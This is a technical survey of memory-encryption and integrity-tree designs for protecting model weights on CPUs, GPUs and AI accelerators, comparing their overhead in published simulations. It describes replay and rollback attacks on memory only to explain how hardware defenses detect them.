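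Gueron makes the same point from the attacker's side. Whichever lines an attacker replaces, one of them is the highest in the tree. The counter above that line is still genuine, so the attacker has to forge the line's tag.

Suppose an attacker rolls back one line of weights whose counter was 1 under the old model and is 2 under the corrected one. The counter in the parent has gone from 5 to 6. The attacker restores the old weights and their tag, along with the old line of counters and its tag. If the current counter is still in the metadata cache, the controller doesn't use the attacker's copy, and the tag on the weights fails the check under value 2. Otherwise, the controller fetches the attacker's line of counters and checks its tag under value 6. This check fails because the old tag was computed with value 5. If the attacker restores the old parent too, the failure moves up one level.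 The attacker can repeat this up to the last level in DRAM, but that level is checked against the root, which the attacker can't reach.

An attacker can also keep the old line in place without recording it, by suppressing a write, as researchers have since done on real machines. Suppose the processor writes the corrected weights, and a board on the memory channel discards both the data and the tag. DRAM still holds the old weights with a valid old tag, but the controller has moved the counter to 2, so the next read fails verification. If the board also discards the line of counters when the cache evicts it, the parent already holds 6, and the old line of counters fails verification under that value. Discarding every write on the path is also detected, as before, because the root is updated inside the chip. The controller detects the attack only at the next read, which would come soon because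 a serving program reads its weights on every pass.

Three assumptions carry the argument:

- **The chip is intact.** Nobody can alter the root or the cached nodes.
- **The keys are secret.** The counters lie in memory as plaintext, so anyone with the MAC key could compute a valid tag for old weights under the current counter.
- **No counter repeats under one key.** The root starts from the same value at each boot, so a machine that kept its key would accept memory recorded at the same point of an earlier session. Gueron's engine draws new keys at every boot for this reason, and stops if a counter ever runs out.

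The guarantee covers only what the memory controller reads and writes, not pages that the operating system has moved to disk. Rogers and colleagues extend it to those pages by keeping the top hash of each one in protected memory and checking the page against it when it returns to memory. A tree also doesn't hide access patterns. It may even add a leak, because programs that share tree nodes can speed up or slow down each other's checks. Taassori demonstrated such a channel on a first-generation SGX machine in *Low Overhead Secure Systems* (2020) and proposed giving each program its own tree.

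### How large the tree grows

Let M be the protected memory in bytes, and let each 64-byte line hold a counters. Each counter protects one line of data, so the counters take up

M / a

bytes. Level 1 of the tree needs one counter for each line of those, which takes M/a² bytes, level 2 takes M/a³, and so on. The levels add up to

M/a² + M/a³ + … ≈ M / (a(a − 1)).

There are M/64 lines of data, and each step upwards divides the number of lines by a. The first step leads to the data's counters, which don't belong to the tree, so the number of levels up to a single top line is

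log_a(M/64) − 1, with the logarithm rounded up.

For a = 8, as in SGX, the counters take 1/8 of the memory and the tree takes 1/56. Saileshwar and colleagues give 2 GB and 292 MB for a machine with 16 GB, which agrees with the formulas. The last column below assumes that only the top line stays on the chip and that the metadata cache is empty.

| Protected memory | Counters | Tree | Levels | Lines fetched for one read |
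|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB | 2 GB | 292 MB | 9 | 11 |
| 140 GB (the example model) | 17.5 GB | 2.5 GB | 10 | 12 |
| 2 TB | 256 GB | 37 GB | 11 | 13 |

Protecting 128 times as much memory adds only two levels to the tree. The problem is the tree's size, which grows in proportion to memory while the metadata cache stays small. Intel avoided the upper levels by ending the tree at a level of 48 lines (3 KB), which fit on the chip. A tree of the same depth over 2 TB would need a 64 MB root, far too large to fit on the chip. The other way to shrink the tree is to pack more counters into each line, because its size falls roughly with the square of the number of counters per line.

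### Delay and bandwidth

Climbing the tree takes time. Saileshwar and colleagues assume a 128 KB metadata cache. In the tree for 16 GB of memory, the levels measure 256 MB, 32 MB, 4 MB, 512 KB and 64 KB, and the rest are smaller. Only the 64 KB level and those above it fit in the cache, so a read at a random address will usually fetch its counter and four tree nodes from memory. Fetching these five one after another would take half a microsecond at 100 nanoseconds per access, the latency Rogers and colleagues simulated.

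Designers can hide most of this delay. The controller has every node's address from the start, so it can request all the missing nodes at once. The processor can also start using the data before the check finishes, as long as it delays any externally visible effects until then.

But the nodes still have to cross the memory channels. The random read above moves seven lines, including the data and its tag, to deliver one line of data. Saileshwar and colleagues stress that using data early does not reduce this traffic, which competes with the program's own reads.

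Integrity checks add less traffic for weights than for randomly accessed data because a model reads its weights mostly in order. Eight neighbouring lines share a line of counters, and 64 share a node at level 1, so the controller fetches each counter line and node only once per pass if the cache keeps it long enough. The counters then add M/8 to the traffic and the tree adds M/56, for a total of M/7. For the example model, this raises traffic from 140 GB to 160 GB per pass if the tags travel with the data in the error-correction bits. If the tags are separate and the controller caches them, the total is 177.5 GB. Gueron's engine does not cache tags, so it fetches a line of them again for every line of data, and the total is 300 GB.

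Memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a processor generates text for one user, because the processor must read all the weights for each new word or part of a word. In that case, the three arrangements would run at about 88, 79 and 47 per cent of the unprotected speed. These estimates are for an ideal cache and perfectly sequential reads, and they exclude the serving program's other memory, which it writes as well as reads.

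## Simulations of integrity trees for server memory

Packing more counters into each line shrinks the tree but leaves fewer bits for each counter, and small counters overflow quickly. Several research designs published since 2018 try to avoid this tradeoff. No server on sale uses them, so the evidence comes from simulators, which model a processor and its memory step by step to estimate how long a workload would take.

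### Split counters and the cost of overflow

An SGX counter line holds eight full 56-bit counters. Split counters save space by storing the high bits once per counter line, in a shared major counter, so each data line needs only a small minor counter. Encryption uses the major counter followed by the minor one. A 64-byte line has 512 bits, so a 64-bit tag and a 64-bit major counter leave 384 bits, enough for 64 minor counters of 6 bits each. One counter line then covers a 4 KB page of data.

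A write normally increments only the line's minor counter. After 64 writes to the same line, that counter runs out of values, and restarting it from zero would repeat a pad. The controller therefore increments the major counter and resets all 64 minor counters. This overflow changes the counter value of every line in the page, so the controller has to read, decrypt, re-encrypt and write back all 64 lines. An overflow inside the tree takes about as much work, because each child's tag depends on a counter that has just changed.

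If a line holds n minor counters of b bits each, a program that keeps writing the same line of data causes an overflow every 2ᵇ writes. Each overflow takes 2n memory accesses, so the worst case is 2n / 2ᵇ extra accesses per write. The minor counters share 384 bits, so doubling n halves b, and the worst-case overhead rises steeply.

| Minor counters per line | Bits each | Writes before overflow | Accesses per overflow | Worst-case extra accesses per write |
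|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24 | 16.8 million | 32 | 0.000002 |
| 32 | 12 | 4,096 | 64 | 0.016 |
| 64 | 6 | 64 | 128 | 2 |
| 128 | 3 | 8 | 256 | 32 |

Saileshwar and colleagues simulated the designs in the last two rows. The version with 128 counters ran 28 per cent slower than the version with 64. It fetched fewer counters, 0.4 per data access instead of 0.5, but overflows added almost one extra memory access per data access, compared with 0.07 in the 64-counter version.

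Model weights should hardly ever cause an overflow, because a server writes them once and then only reads them. The slowdown depends on how many counters cross the memory channels on each pass. With 64 counters per line, the counters and tree add 2.2 GB per pass for the 140 GB example model, compared with 20 GB for an SGX-style tree. Under the same ideal assumptions as before, text generation would run at about 98 per cent of the unprotected speed instead of 88 per cent, if the tags travel in the error-correction bits. Using 128 counters per line instead of 64 would raise this by less than one percentage point.

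### VAULT: larger counters higher in the tree

Counters higher in the tree increase more often. A level 1 counter increases whenever the metadata cache evicts a changed line of counters for one page, and a level 2 counter collects such changes from many pages. Taassori, Shafiee and Balasubramonian, in *VAULT* (2018), therefore gave the upper levels fewer but larger counters per line. A line of data counters holds 64, a level 1 line holds 32 counters of 12 bits each, and a line at any higher level holds 16 counters of 24 bits each. By their count, the tree for 64 GB of memory has seven levels, compared with ten for an SGX-style tree.

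The smallest counters, those for the data, still overflow. VAULT removes the 64-bit tag from their line, which frees one more bit for each counter and doubles the number of writes before an overflow. The controller instead encrypts the whole line of counters, using the parent's counter as an input. If an attacker restores an old line, it decrypts under the new parent value to random numbers, and the tag on the data then fails to match. The controller needs 40 to 80 processor cycles to decrypt the line before it can use the counters.

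Once the tree is small, the tags on the data take up the most space, at 12.5 per cent of memory. Taassori and colleagues compress each line of data before encrypting it. If the line shrinks from 64 bytes to 56 or fewer, the tag fits in the space left over. The uncompressed lines in each group of four share one tag, so the controller has to fetch all of them to check any one. The flag that records whether a line is compressed takes up the bit that the encryption had freed.

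The share of compressible lines ranged from 0.08 to 99.99 per cent, depending on the program. Trained weights would probably compress badly, because the low bits of each number look random. Sharing tags would still add little overhead for a model that reads its weights in order, since it fetches the neighbouring lines anyway.

In a simulation of 21 programs on a machine with 16 GB of memory, programs ran 3.7 times as fast with VAULT and shared tags as with SGX. The simulation assumed that SGX takes 40,000 cycles to swap a page into its protected region, and programs using SGX took on average 5.55 times as long as they did with unprotected memory. Extending SGX's tree to all 16 GB, which removes the swaps, reduced this to 1.71 times. VAULT with shared tags reduced it to 1.5 times, which is still a one-third loss of speed. Most of the gain therefore came from ending the swaps. The new tree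 and tags contributed a factor of only about 1.14, though they also cut the space for metadata from 26.6 to 4.7 per cent of memory.

### Synergy: the tag in the error-correction chip

If tags lie in separate lines and the controller does not cache them, every data read needs a second memory access. *SYNERGY* (Saileshwar, Nair and colleagues, 2018) removes this access by storing a 64-bit tag in the memory chip that servers already have for an error-correcting code. In the modelled memory modules, the processor reads this chip at the same time as the eight data chips, so the tag arrives with the data.

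The tag can also detect memory faults, because a failing chip changes the data just as an attacker would. Repairing the data also requires 8 bytes of parity, the XOR of the contents of all nine chips. When a tag does not match, the controller treats one chip as faulty, rebuilds its contents from the parity and the other eight chips, and checks the tag again. It tries each chip in turn and reports an attack only if every attempt fails.

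These repeated checks give a forger up to 16 chances per attempt, which makes the 64-bit tag about as strong as a 60-bit one. Gueron's engine instead locks the machine at the first mismatch, which would be a nuisance in a large server, where memory chips fail naturally.

The nine chips had no room for the parity beside the data, so Synergy needed an extra write to update the parity after each data write. Newer memory should avoid this extra write. Wang and colleagues describe a layout for DDR5 modules, which typically have 16 bytes of error-correction space per line, enough for both the tag and the parity.

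Synergy ran 20 per cent faster than a protected baseline with eight counters per line and separate tags. Unprotected memory ran 112 per cent faster than the same baseline, so Synergy reached about 57 per cent of the unprotected speed. Its advantage over the baseline fell to 6 per cent when Saileshwar and colleagues raised the number of memory channels from two to eight, because bandwidth then limited the programs less. More channels would not help text generation in the same way, since it can use all the bandwidth a machine has.

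For weights, moving the tags improves speed more than shrinking the tree further. With 64 counters per line and tags in separate, uncached lines, the example model would run at about 50 per cent of the unprotected speed. Caching the tags would raise this to 88 per cent, and storing them in the error-correction bits, to 98 per cent.

### Morphable counters

Morphable counters fit 128 counters into a line and avoid most of the overflows that 3-bit counters would cause. Saileshwar and colleagues first checked which counters were in use when lines of 64 split counters overflowed. In 27 of their 28 workloads, more than three-quarters of the overflows happened in lines where the program was using either fewer than a quarter of the counters or all of them. Counters inside the tree are often used sparsely because busy pages lie among idle ones, while counters for data are often used evenly because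 programs tend to write a whole page at a time. The controller therefore has one format for sparse lines and another for full ones, and switches between them as the pattern changes.

#### Zero counter compression

The format for sparse lines is called zero counter compression. The tag takes 64 of the 512 bits, and the major counter and some format fields take up to another 64. The next 128 bits form a bit-vector with one bit per minor counter, which is 1 if that counter is nonzero. The nonzero minor counters share the remaining 256 bits equally.

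| Minor counters in use | Bits for each | Values each can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 17 to 32 | 8 | 256 |
| 33 to 36 | 7 | 128 |
| 37 to 42 | 6 | 64 |
| 43 to 51 | 5 | 32 |
| 52 to 64 | 4 | 16 |

To read counter 40, the controller checks bit 40 of the bit-vector. If the bit is 0, the minor counter is zero, so the value is the major counter. If the bit is 1, the controller counts the 1s before bit 40. If there are eleven, it adds the twelfth entry in the shared 256 bits to the major counter. This lookup takes far less work than an AES computation.

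When a program writes to a line of data whose minor counter was zero, the 256 bits must hold one more nonzero counter, and the controller may have to repack all the counters with fewer bits each. If a counter no longer fits, it overflows. The controller then raises the major counter by one more than the largest minor counter, so that no value repeats, resets the minor counters to zero, and re-encrypts all 128 lines of data.

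#### Re-basing

When more than 64 counters are in use, the controller drops the bit-vector and gives all 128 counters 3 bits each. A 3-bit counter can only count to 7, but re-basing can often prevent an overflow.

Three minor counters of 5, 6 and 7 under a major counter of 100 have full values of 105, 106 and 107. If the program writes to the third line of data, that line needs the value 108, but 8 does not fit in 3 bits. Without re-basing, the controller would set the major counter to 108 and all the minor counters to 0, so all three full values would become 108. The controller would then have to re-encrypt the first two lines, even though the program wrote only to the third.

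With re-basing, the controller subtracts the smallest minor counter, 5, from all three and adds it to the major counter. The major counter becomes 105 and the minor counters become 0, 1 and 2, so the full values are still 105, 106 and 107. The controller can then raise the last minor counter to 3, which makes the full values 105, 106 and 108. Only the line that the program wrote needs a new pad.

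Re-basing fails if any minor counter is zero, because there is nothing to subtract. A line of 128 counters covers two 4 KB pages, and a program may be writing to only one of them. The format therefore gives each set of 64 counters its own 7-bit base, which acts as the low bits of the major counter. If a set contains a zero, the controller resets only that set and re-encrypts 64 lines of data. If a base overflows, the controller re-encrypts all 128 lines and returns to the zero-counter-compression format.

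Loading new weights over old ones is close to the ideal case for re-basing, because the program writes every line of a page once before it writes any line again.

#### The worst case

A line of morphable counters can take more than 500 writes before an overflow if the program spreads them evenly, but a hostile program can force an overflow with 67 writes. It first writes once to each of 52 lines of data, which shrinks every counter to 4 bits. It then writes 15 more times to one of those lines. The last write would raise that line's counter to 16, but a 4-bit counter can only count to 15.

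Saileshwar and colleagues point out that ordinary split counters are slightly more prone to overflow, since they can overflow after 64 writes. However, an overflow of morphable counters re-encrypts twice as many lines, which adds about 3.8 accesses per write in the worst case, compared with 2 for split counters. A tenant on a shared server could use this write pattern to slow down its neighbours. Saileshwar and colleagues suggest that the memory controller throttle the overflow traffic of the program that causes it.

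#### Set-up and results

Saileshwar and colleagues used USIMM, a memory simulator, to model four cores at 3.2 GHz with 16 GB of DDR3 memory on two channels and a 128 KB metadata cache. They ran 28 memory-intensive workloads from SPEC 2006, a standard set of processor benchmarks, and GAP, a set of programs that process large graphs. Each run executed 25 billion instructions to bring the counters to realistic values, then another 5 billion for measurement. All the designs they compared stored their tags in the error-correction chip, as Synergy does.

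For 16 GB of memory, the tree took 8.5 MB with VAULT, 4 MB with 64 split counters per line and 1 MB with morphable counters. More of a smaller tree fits in the metadata cache, so the controller fetches fewer nodes from memory. The simulated system ran 6.3 per cent faster on average with morphable counters than with the 64-counter design, and up to 28.3 per cent faster. It ran 13.5 per cent faster on average than with VAULT.

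The 6.3 per cent gain is over the 64-counter design, which is also protected, so it does not measure the slowdown from protection. Unprotected memory was 40 per cent faster than the 64-counter design. On those figures, morphable counters reached about 76 per cent of the unprotected speed, compared with 71 per cent for 64 split counters and 67 per cent for VAULT, and closed less than a sixth of the gap between the 64-counter design and unprotected memory.

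Programs with scattered memory accesses gained most from morphable counters. Programs that read memory mostly in order, such as libquantum, a quantum computer simulator, ran no faster than with 64 split counters. Doubling the metadata cache to 256 KB reduced the average gain to 3.3 per cent, and halving it to 64 KB raised the gain to 11 per cent. Moving the tags out of the error-correction chip slowed both designs by 29 per cent, several times the gain from morphable counters. This fits the estimate for weights, in which the location of the tags also mattered more than the number of counters per line.

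### The same trees at 2 TB

A large server may have 2 TB of memory, 128 times as much as the simulated machine. Each level of the tree is the size of the level below it divided by the number of counters per line, and the top level is a single line. With 64 split counters per line, the levels measure 512 MB, 8 MB, 128 KB, 2 KB and 64 bytes. With morphable counters, they measure 128 MB, 1 MB, 8 KB and 64 bytes.

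| Design | Tree for 16 GB | Levels | Counters for 2 TB | Tree for 2 TB | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX-style, 8 per line | 292 MB | 9 | 256 GB | 37 GB | 11 |
| VAULT, 64, 32 and 16 per line | 8.5 MB | 6 | 32 GB | 1.1 GB | 7 |
| Split counters, 64 per line | 4 MB | 4 | 32 GB | 520 MB | 5 |
| Morphable counters, 128 per line | 1 MB | 3 | 16 GB | 129 MB | 4 |

Both compact trees gain only one level, but a read at a random address requires more fetches from memory if the metadata cache stays at 128 KB. With morphable counters on 16 GB, the controller usually has to fetch the data's counter and at most one tree node, because the 8 KB level above fits in the cache. On 2 TB, it has to fetch the counter and up to two nodes. A manufacturer could enlarge the cache, but many more cores would be competing for it. The simulated slowdowns for random access are therefore more likely to be too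 low than too high for a 2 TB server.

Reading weights in order avoids most of this problem. The remaining extra traffic is about 1.6 per cent with 64 counters per line and 0.8 per cent with 128, regardless of memory size.

### Other ways to cut the cost

#### Using counters earlier

A 128 KB metadata cache is too small for programs that access scattered addresses in a large memory. The last-level cache is the largest on the processor chip, and Wang, Kotra and Jian found in *Eager Memory Cryptography in Caches* (2022) that storing counters there too reduced the extra memory traffic of morphable counters from 105 to 59 per cent of the data traffic.

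But the last-level cache is slow to reach. On a 28-core Intel processor, Wang and colleagues measured an average of 23 nanoseconds, about as long as an access to DRAM. The memory controller also cannot start looking for a counter until the data is found to be missing from that cache. Their design, EMCC, therefore keeps counters in each core's second-level cache, which handles requests earlier, and also moves half of the AES circuits there. The core can then request the data and its counter at nearly the same time, and compute the pad while the data is on its way.

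In a simulation of four cores with 128 GB of memory, EMCC was 7 per cent faster than morphable counters on average and 12.5 per cent faster at best. Its advantage grew when the memory had eight channels instead of one, whereas Synergy's shrank with more channels. EMCC mainly reduces waiting time, while Synergy reduces bandwidth use, so EMCC would probably help less with a model that reads its weights in order.

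EMCC still detects replay and requires no trust in anything outside the processor chip. It assumes that counters in a core's cache leak nothing useful to other programs that later run on that core. Wang and colleagues argue that cached data is already a better target for such spying than the counters, but they did not test this.

#### Switching between encryption modes

Counter-light, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, gives up freshness for speed. It writes data in counter mode while the memory channels have spare bandwidth and switches to a mode without counters, such as AES-XTS, when they are busy. The controller counts memory accesses in each 100-microsecond period and switches when the count passes 60 per cent of the maximum.

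The memory controller stores each line's counter in the line's error-correction parity, so reads need no extra memory access. It XORs the counter into the parity when it writes the line and recovers it on a read by XORing the parity with the data and the tag. A reserved value marks lines encrypted without a counter. The controller also keeps a small table of AES results for common counter values, so it can often produce the pad almost as soon as the data arrives.

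In simulation, programs with irregular access patterns ran at 98 per cent of their unprotected speed. On a real Intel server, encryption without counters slowed the same programs by 9 per cent on average. Model weights would stay encrypted in whichever mode the controller was using when the server loaded them. That would probably be counter mode, because storage delivers data much more slowly than memory can accept it.

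Counter-light's overhead is 2 per cent, but it protects memory less than a full integrity tree does. The controller checks the tree when it writes, so an attacker can't roll back a counter and make a pad repeat. It does not check the tree when it reads, so an attacker can replay an old line together with its tag and parity. An owner of weights who chose Counter-light would have to assume that nobody with access to the memory would replay old lines.

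Counter-light also depends on a new method of combining two AES results into a pad. Wang and colleagues tried to break the simplest case with an equation solver, which had found no solution after more than two months. This is much weaker evidence of security than Gueron's proof for the SGX engine.

#### Trusting more than the processor

SecDDR (2023) replaces the tree with protection for the memory interface, the connection between the memory controller and the memory chips. If both ends count their messages, as NVIDIA's design does on the PCIe link, a replayed reply or a suppressed write makes the counts differ and a later check fails. This avoids the traffic of a tree, but the memory module has to contain a circuit with a secret key. The owner must trust that circuit, its manufacturer and everyone who handled the module. The scheme would stop an interposer in the socket, but not an attacker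 who had extracted the key from the module.

Toleo keeps the counters, or version numbers, in a separate trusted memory. An attacker who cannot alter that memory cannot roll the counters back, so the counters need no tree. With 64 split counters per line, the counters for 2 TB would take 32 GB, far too much for a processor chip but a reasonable size for a separate device. Toleo also requires that this device and its link to the processor resist tampering as well as the processor does.

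Neither assumption seems worth making for weights alone, since a tree with 64 counters per line should add only about 2 per cent overhead to sequential reads. SecDDR and Toleo are more useful for programs that make random accesses across terabytes of memory.

IvLeague (2024) gives each security domain, such as a virtual machine, its own integrity tree. This mainly improves privacy, by removing the timing leak between programs that share tree nodes. The processor remains the only trusted part, but it now has to protect a root for every domain and correctly record which pages belong to which tree.

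### How far the simulations can be trusted

The tree sizes come from simple arithmetic and should hold on any machine. The rankings of designs are also fairly reliable where one group ran them all in the same simulator with the same programs. Estimates of the total slowdown are much less certain. Saileshwar and colleagues found that morphable counters and their overflows added about 0.5 memory accesses per data access. Wang and colleagues, who chose irregular programs, found 1.05 with a counter cache of the same total size.

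None of the five papers on VAULT, Synergy, morphable counters, EMCC and Counter-light includes a language model workload. The largest program in the study of morphable counters used 12.2 GB, less than a tenth of the example model's size. The runs were also short. The VAULT simulations replayed 4 million memory accesses per program, whereas one pass through 140 GB of weights takes 2.2 billion. A short sample may be enough to represent steady sequential reading, but it would miss what happens while a server loads a model or handles many users at once.

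Simulations estimate a design's speed but cannot show that it is secure. Taassori and colleagues thank a reviewer, Rob Johnson, for pointing out "a couple of vulnerabilities that we had not anticipated" in VAULT. A manufacturer would need to analyse the security of each scheme afresh, find room on the chip for the extra circuits, and test them with real memory faults. The closest check against real hardware is still Gueron's test of one program on SGX, whose tree covered only 96 MB.

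## Simulations of memory protection for GPUs and AI accelerators

GPUs tolerate memory latency better than CPUs do. A GPU keeps thousands of threads ready and runs some of them while others wait for data, so a few extra nanoseconds of decryption on each read barely slow it down. But when a GPU generates text for one user, reading the weights uses nearly all of its memory bandwidth, so every counter, tree node or MAC that crosses the memory bus delays the next weight. A GPU would therefore gain little from a design such as EMCC, which reduces latency, but could gain a lot from one that reduces memory traffic.

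Researchers have simulated memory protection for GPUs and for accelerators, which are chips built mainly for neural networks, such as Google's TPU. Most of these designs assume DDR or GDDR (the DRAM used in graphics cards), whose chips sit on the circuit board where an attacker can reach them. Manufacturers rely on the package to protect HBM, so an owner who expects attackers to open the package of a data-centre GPU would need a similar design for HBM.

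### Encryption speed and counter traffic on GPUs

An encryption engine that keeps up with a processor's DDR memory is too slow for a GPU. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020) considers a GPU with one engine in each memory controller. Together the engines handle 48 GB/s, far less than GDDR can deliver. At that rate, reading the 140 GB example model once would take 2.9 seconds. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) reports that high-end GPUs can provide up to 3 TB/s. Two GPUs with that bandwidth could read the model in 23 milliseconds without encryption.

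More AES circuits would solve this problem. Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *GuardNN*, estimate that 344 small engines could keep up with the 34 GB/s memory of Google's first TPU, adding 0.3 per cent to the chip's area and 1.8 per cent to its power. Enough of these engines for 3 TB/s would occupy about 94 square millimetres and draw about 117 watts on an old 28-nanometre manufacturing process. A current process would reduce both figures considerably, so encryption at full speed looks practical, though it would still take some area and power.

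Counter mode is harder to justify on a GPU than on a CPU. It hides the delay of AES on a CPU, but a GPU can hide that delay without it, and using it requires the GPU to fetch counters as well. The SEAL study found that counter mode performed worse than encryption without counters when the counter cache was small.

Three GPU designs reduce this traffic without help from the program. Common Counters (Na and colleagues, 2021) relies on the tendency of GPU programs to write all of a large memory area the same number of times. The chip keeps a few common counter values and a compact map of the areas that share them, so most reads don't need to fetch a counter from memory. The design suits model weights well because all of a newly loaded model's weights have the same write count.

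GPUs spread neighbouring addresses over many memory controllers, so one line of counters can cover data behind several controllers, and each of them then has to fetch its own copy. PSSM (2021) gives each controller only the counters and MACs for its own data, and fetches them in smaller pieces.

Plutus (2023) skips the MAC check when a decrypted block contains values that the program uses often, since altered ciphertext would rarely decrypt to such values. Trained weights repeat less than most program data, so Plutus would probably skip fewer checks on them.

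### How MGX calculates its counters

The accelerator designs go further and store no counters in memory. *MGX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2022) relies on the fact that a neural network's schedule is fixed before it runs, so the compiler can determine which blocks of data the chip will write and in what order. A small program on the chip's control processor can therefore calculate how many times the chip has written each block.

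MGX calls this count a version number and uses it as the counter in ordinary counter-mode encryption. The chip must never use the same version for two writes to one address, because that would repeat a pad. Each read must use the version of the last write to that address, or the data will decrypt to noise.

Hua and colleagues illustrate this with the multiplication of two matrices, A and B, too big for the chip to handle at once. The program splits A into two tiles, B into four, and the result C into two. A and B are already in memory with version number n.

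1. The chip multiplies A₁ by B₁ and writes the partial result C₁ with version n + 1.
2. It multiplies A₁ by B₂ and writes the partial result C₂, also with version n + 1. The pads still differ because the addresses do.
3. It reads C₁ back with version n + 1, adds the product of A₂ and B₃, and writes the final C₁ with version n + 2.
4. It does the same for C₂ with the product of A₂ and B₄.
5. The next layer of the network reads both tiles with version n + 2.

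The chip only reads A and B, so it uses version n for them throughout.

If an attacker copies the partial C₁ and its MAC after step 1 and puts them back after step 3, the old MAC fails the check. The MAC covers the data, the address and the version, and the chip now checks against version n + 2. In an SGX-style design, the attacker could also try to restore the old counter, which is why that design needs a tree. MGX needs no tree because it keeps no counter in memory for an attacker to restore.

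With one version number per layer, the chip needs to store only about 1 KB for a network of 127 layers. Each version number is 64 bits long, and Hua and colleagues calculate that a network of 1,000 layers could process 1,000 inputs a second for 280,000 years before the numbers ran out.

MGX allows reads in any order, since reading doesn't change a version. It also allows writes in any order, provided that each address is written only once per version. However, its security depends on correct software. SGX hardware raises the counter at every write regardless of the program, whereas in MGX a mistake in the compiled program could reuse a version and expose the XOR of two blocks. The attestation report therefore has to cover this program, and the owner has to trust the compiler that produced it.

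### Weights in inference and in training

Weights are the easiest data to protect during serving. The server writes them once and then only reads them, so one version number covers all 140 GB. The chip raises that number when the owner loads another model. If an attacker restores lines of a withdrawn model written under version 1, the chip checks them under version 2 and rejects them. The scheme works equally well for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each piece of text, because only its reads are irregular.

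Training rewrites the weights at every step, and MGX raises their version number each time. One number is still enough if each step updates every weight. If an owner fine-tunes only a few layers, the others would keep their old version, so the program would need a separate number for each group of layers it updates together.

Training also writes gradients, which it uses to adjust each weight, and must save every layer's intermediate results until it has calculated the gradients. MGX gives gradients their own version numbers. The same method should work for the running averages that many training programs keep for each weight, because those also change once per step.

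Freshness matters more in training than in inference because training writes thousands of versions of the weights to the same addresses under the same key. An attacker who blocked a write could undo part of a training step, but the chip would detect this when it next read the weights because the version number rises at every step.

Even during inference, each layer writes activations, the intermediate results that the next layer reads. If a layer writes its output once, MGX can build the version number from the layer's number and the number of inputs so far, both of which are available on the chip.

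### The cost of the remaining MACs

Without counters or a tree to fetch, the remaining extra traffic comes from the MACs. An 8-byte MAC for every 64 bytes of data increases traffic by one-eighth. But accelerators move data in much larger pieces, so one MAC can cover a larger block. The table shows the effect for the example model, assuming that memory bandwidth is the only limit on speed and that the chip fetches each MAC once per pass.

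| Data covered by each 8-byte MAC | MACs for 140 GB | Extra traffic | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 17.5 GB | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| 512 bytes | 2.2 GB | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 1 KB | 1.1 GB | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 4 KB | 0.27 GB | 0.2% | 0.2% |

These losses are upper limits, because a server that batches requests from many users uses each weight several times per read. Arithmetic then starts to limit its speed, and the extra memory traffic matters less.

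Larger blocks don't make a MAC easier to forge, but they do have three costs:

- **Small reads.** The chip has to fetch a whole block to check any part of it. With 4 KB blocks, reading 64 bytes at a random address moves 64 times as much data as the program needs.
- **Small writes.** To change part of a block, the chip first has to read and check the rest, then compute a new MAC over everything.
- **Delay.** The chip can't finish the check until the last byte of the block arrives, so it must either wait or start working with unchecked data.

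None of this matters much for weights. Even the embedding table, which the model reads one row at a time, has long rows. A row of 8,192 two-byte numbers fills four 4 KB blocks.

The key-value cache is harder to protect. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and stores two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, to avoid recomputing them for the next one. Suppose each of the example model's 80 layers writes 2 KB of keys and 2 KB of values per token, which is typical for its size. If a MAC covers 4 KB, the keys of two successive tokens share a block. The chip computes one MAC after writing the first token's keys and another after adding the second's. If the version number hasn't changed, both MACs are valid, and an attacker could restore the half-filled block. The chip could raise the version and re-encrypt the block, but using blocks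 of 2 KB or less for the cache would be simpler.

The cache also needs new version numbers when the server gives its memory to another conversation. Serving programs usually divide the cache into pages. If each page holds 16 tokens, 20 GB of cache has about 3,800 pages, and an 8-byte version number for each would take 30 KB, which is small enough to keep on the chip.

Memory capacity may be a better reason than speed to choose large blocks. Two H100s have 160 GB, and the weights leave 20 GB of it for everything else. With a MAC for every 64 bytes, the MACs for the weights take 17.5 GB of that, leaving 2.5 GB for a cache of only about 7,000 tokens. With a MAC for every 4 KB of weights, the cache can hold about 60,000 tokens.

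### What the accelerator simulations found

Hua and colleagues published three sets of results for closely related designs. Each compares the new design with an SGX-style tree on the same simulated accelerator. The first set is for an early version of MGX, *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020). The slowdowns below are relative to the same accelerator without protection.

| Design | Simulated accelerator | Extra traffic, SGX-style | Slowdown, SGX-style | Slowdown, new design |
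|---|---|---|---|---|
| MgX (2020), inference | CHaiDNN, DDR3 memory | 29.0% | 15% | Under 1% |
| MgX (2020), training | CHaiDNN, DDR3 memory | 33.9% | 24% | Under 1% |
| GuardNN, inference | Similar to first TPU, DDR4 memory | 35.3% | 25% | About 5% |
| GuardNN, training | Similar to first TPU, DDR4 memory | 37.8% | 29% | About 7% |
| MGX (2022), inference | Modelled with SCALE-Sim | 36.1% | 28% on average with training | 3.2% |
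| MGX (2022), training | Modelled with SCALE-Sim | 40.4% | 28% on average with inference | 4.7% |

CHaiDNN is an open-source accelerator from the chip maker Xilinx, and SCALE-Sim is an open-source simulator of neural-network accelerators. The GuardNN paper reports average slowdowns of 1.05 and 1.07 per cent, but the correct figures are probably 5 and 7 per cent, because its comparison with other methods gives 1.05 times, or 5 per cent, for one of the networks.

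The baseline traffic is believable, because an ideal SGX-style tree with cached tags would raise the example model's traffic from 140 to 177.5 GB, or 27 per cent, which is close to the 29 per cent in the 2020 simulation. That study also varied the cache for counters and MACs between 1 and 8 KB, which changed running time by less than 1.2 per cent. Extending the tree from 128 MB to 8 GB of memory made a difference of less than 0.2 per cent. Both results are expected for a program that streams through its data, because it uses each counter line for a group of neighbouring data blocks and then doesn't need it again until the next pass, and it rarely needs the upper levels of the tree.

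The new designs cut extra memory traffic during inference to 0.8 per cent for MgX, which used one MAC per kilobyte, and 2.4 per cent for GuardNN. GuardNN with encryption alone was still about 4 per cent slower than with no protection, so most of its remaining slowdown came from encryption rather than the MACs.

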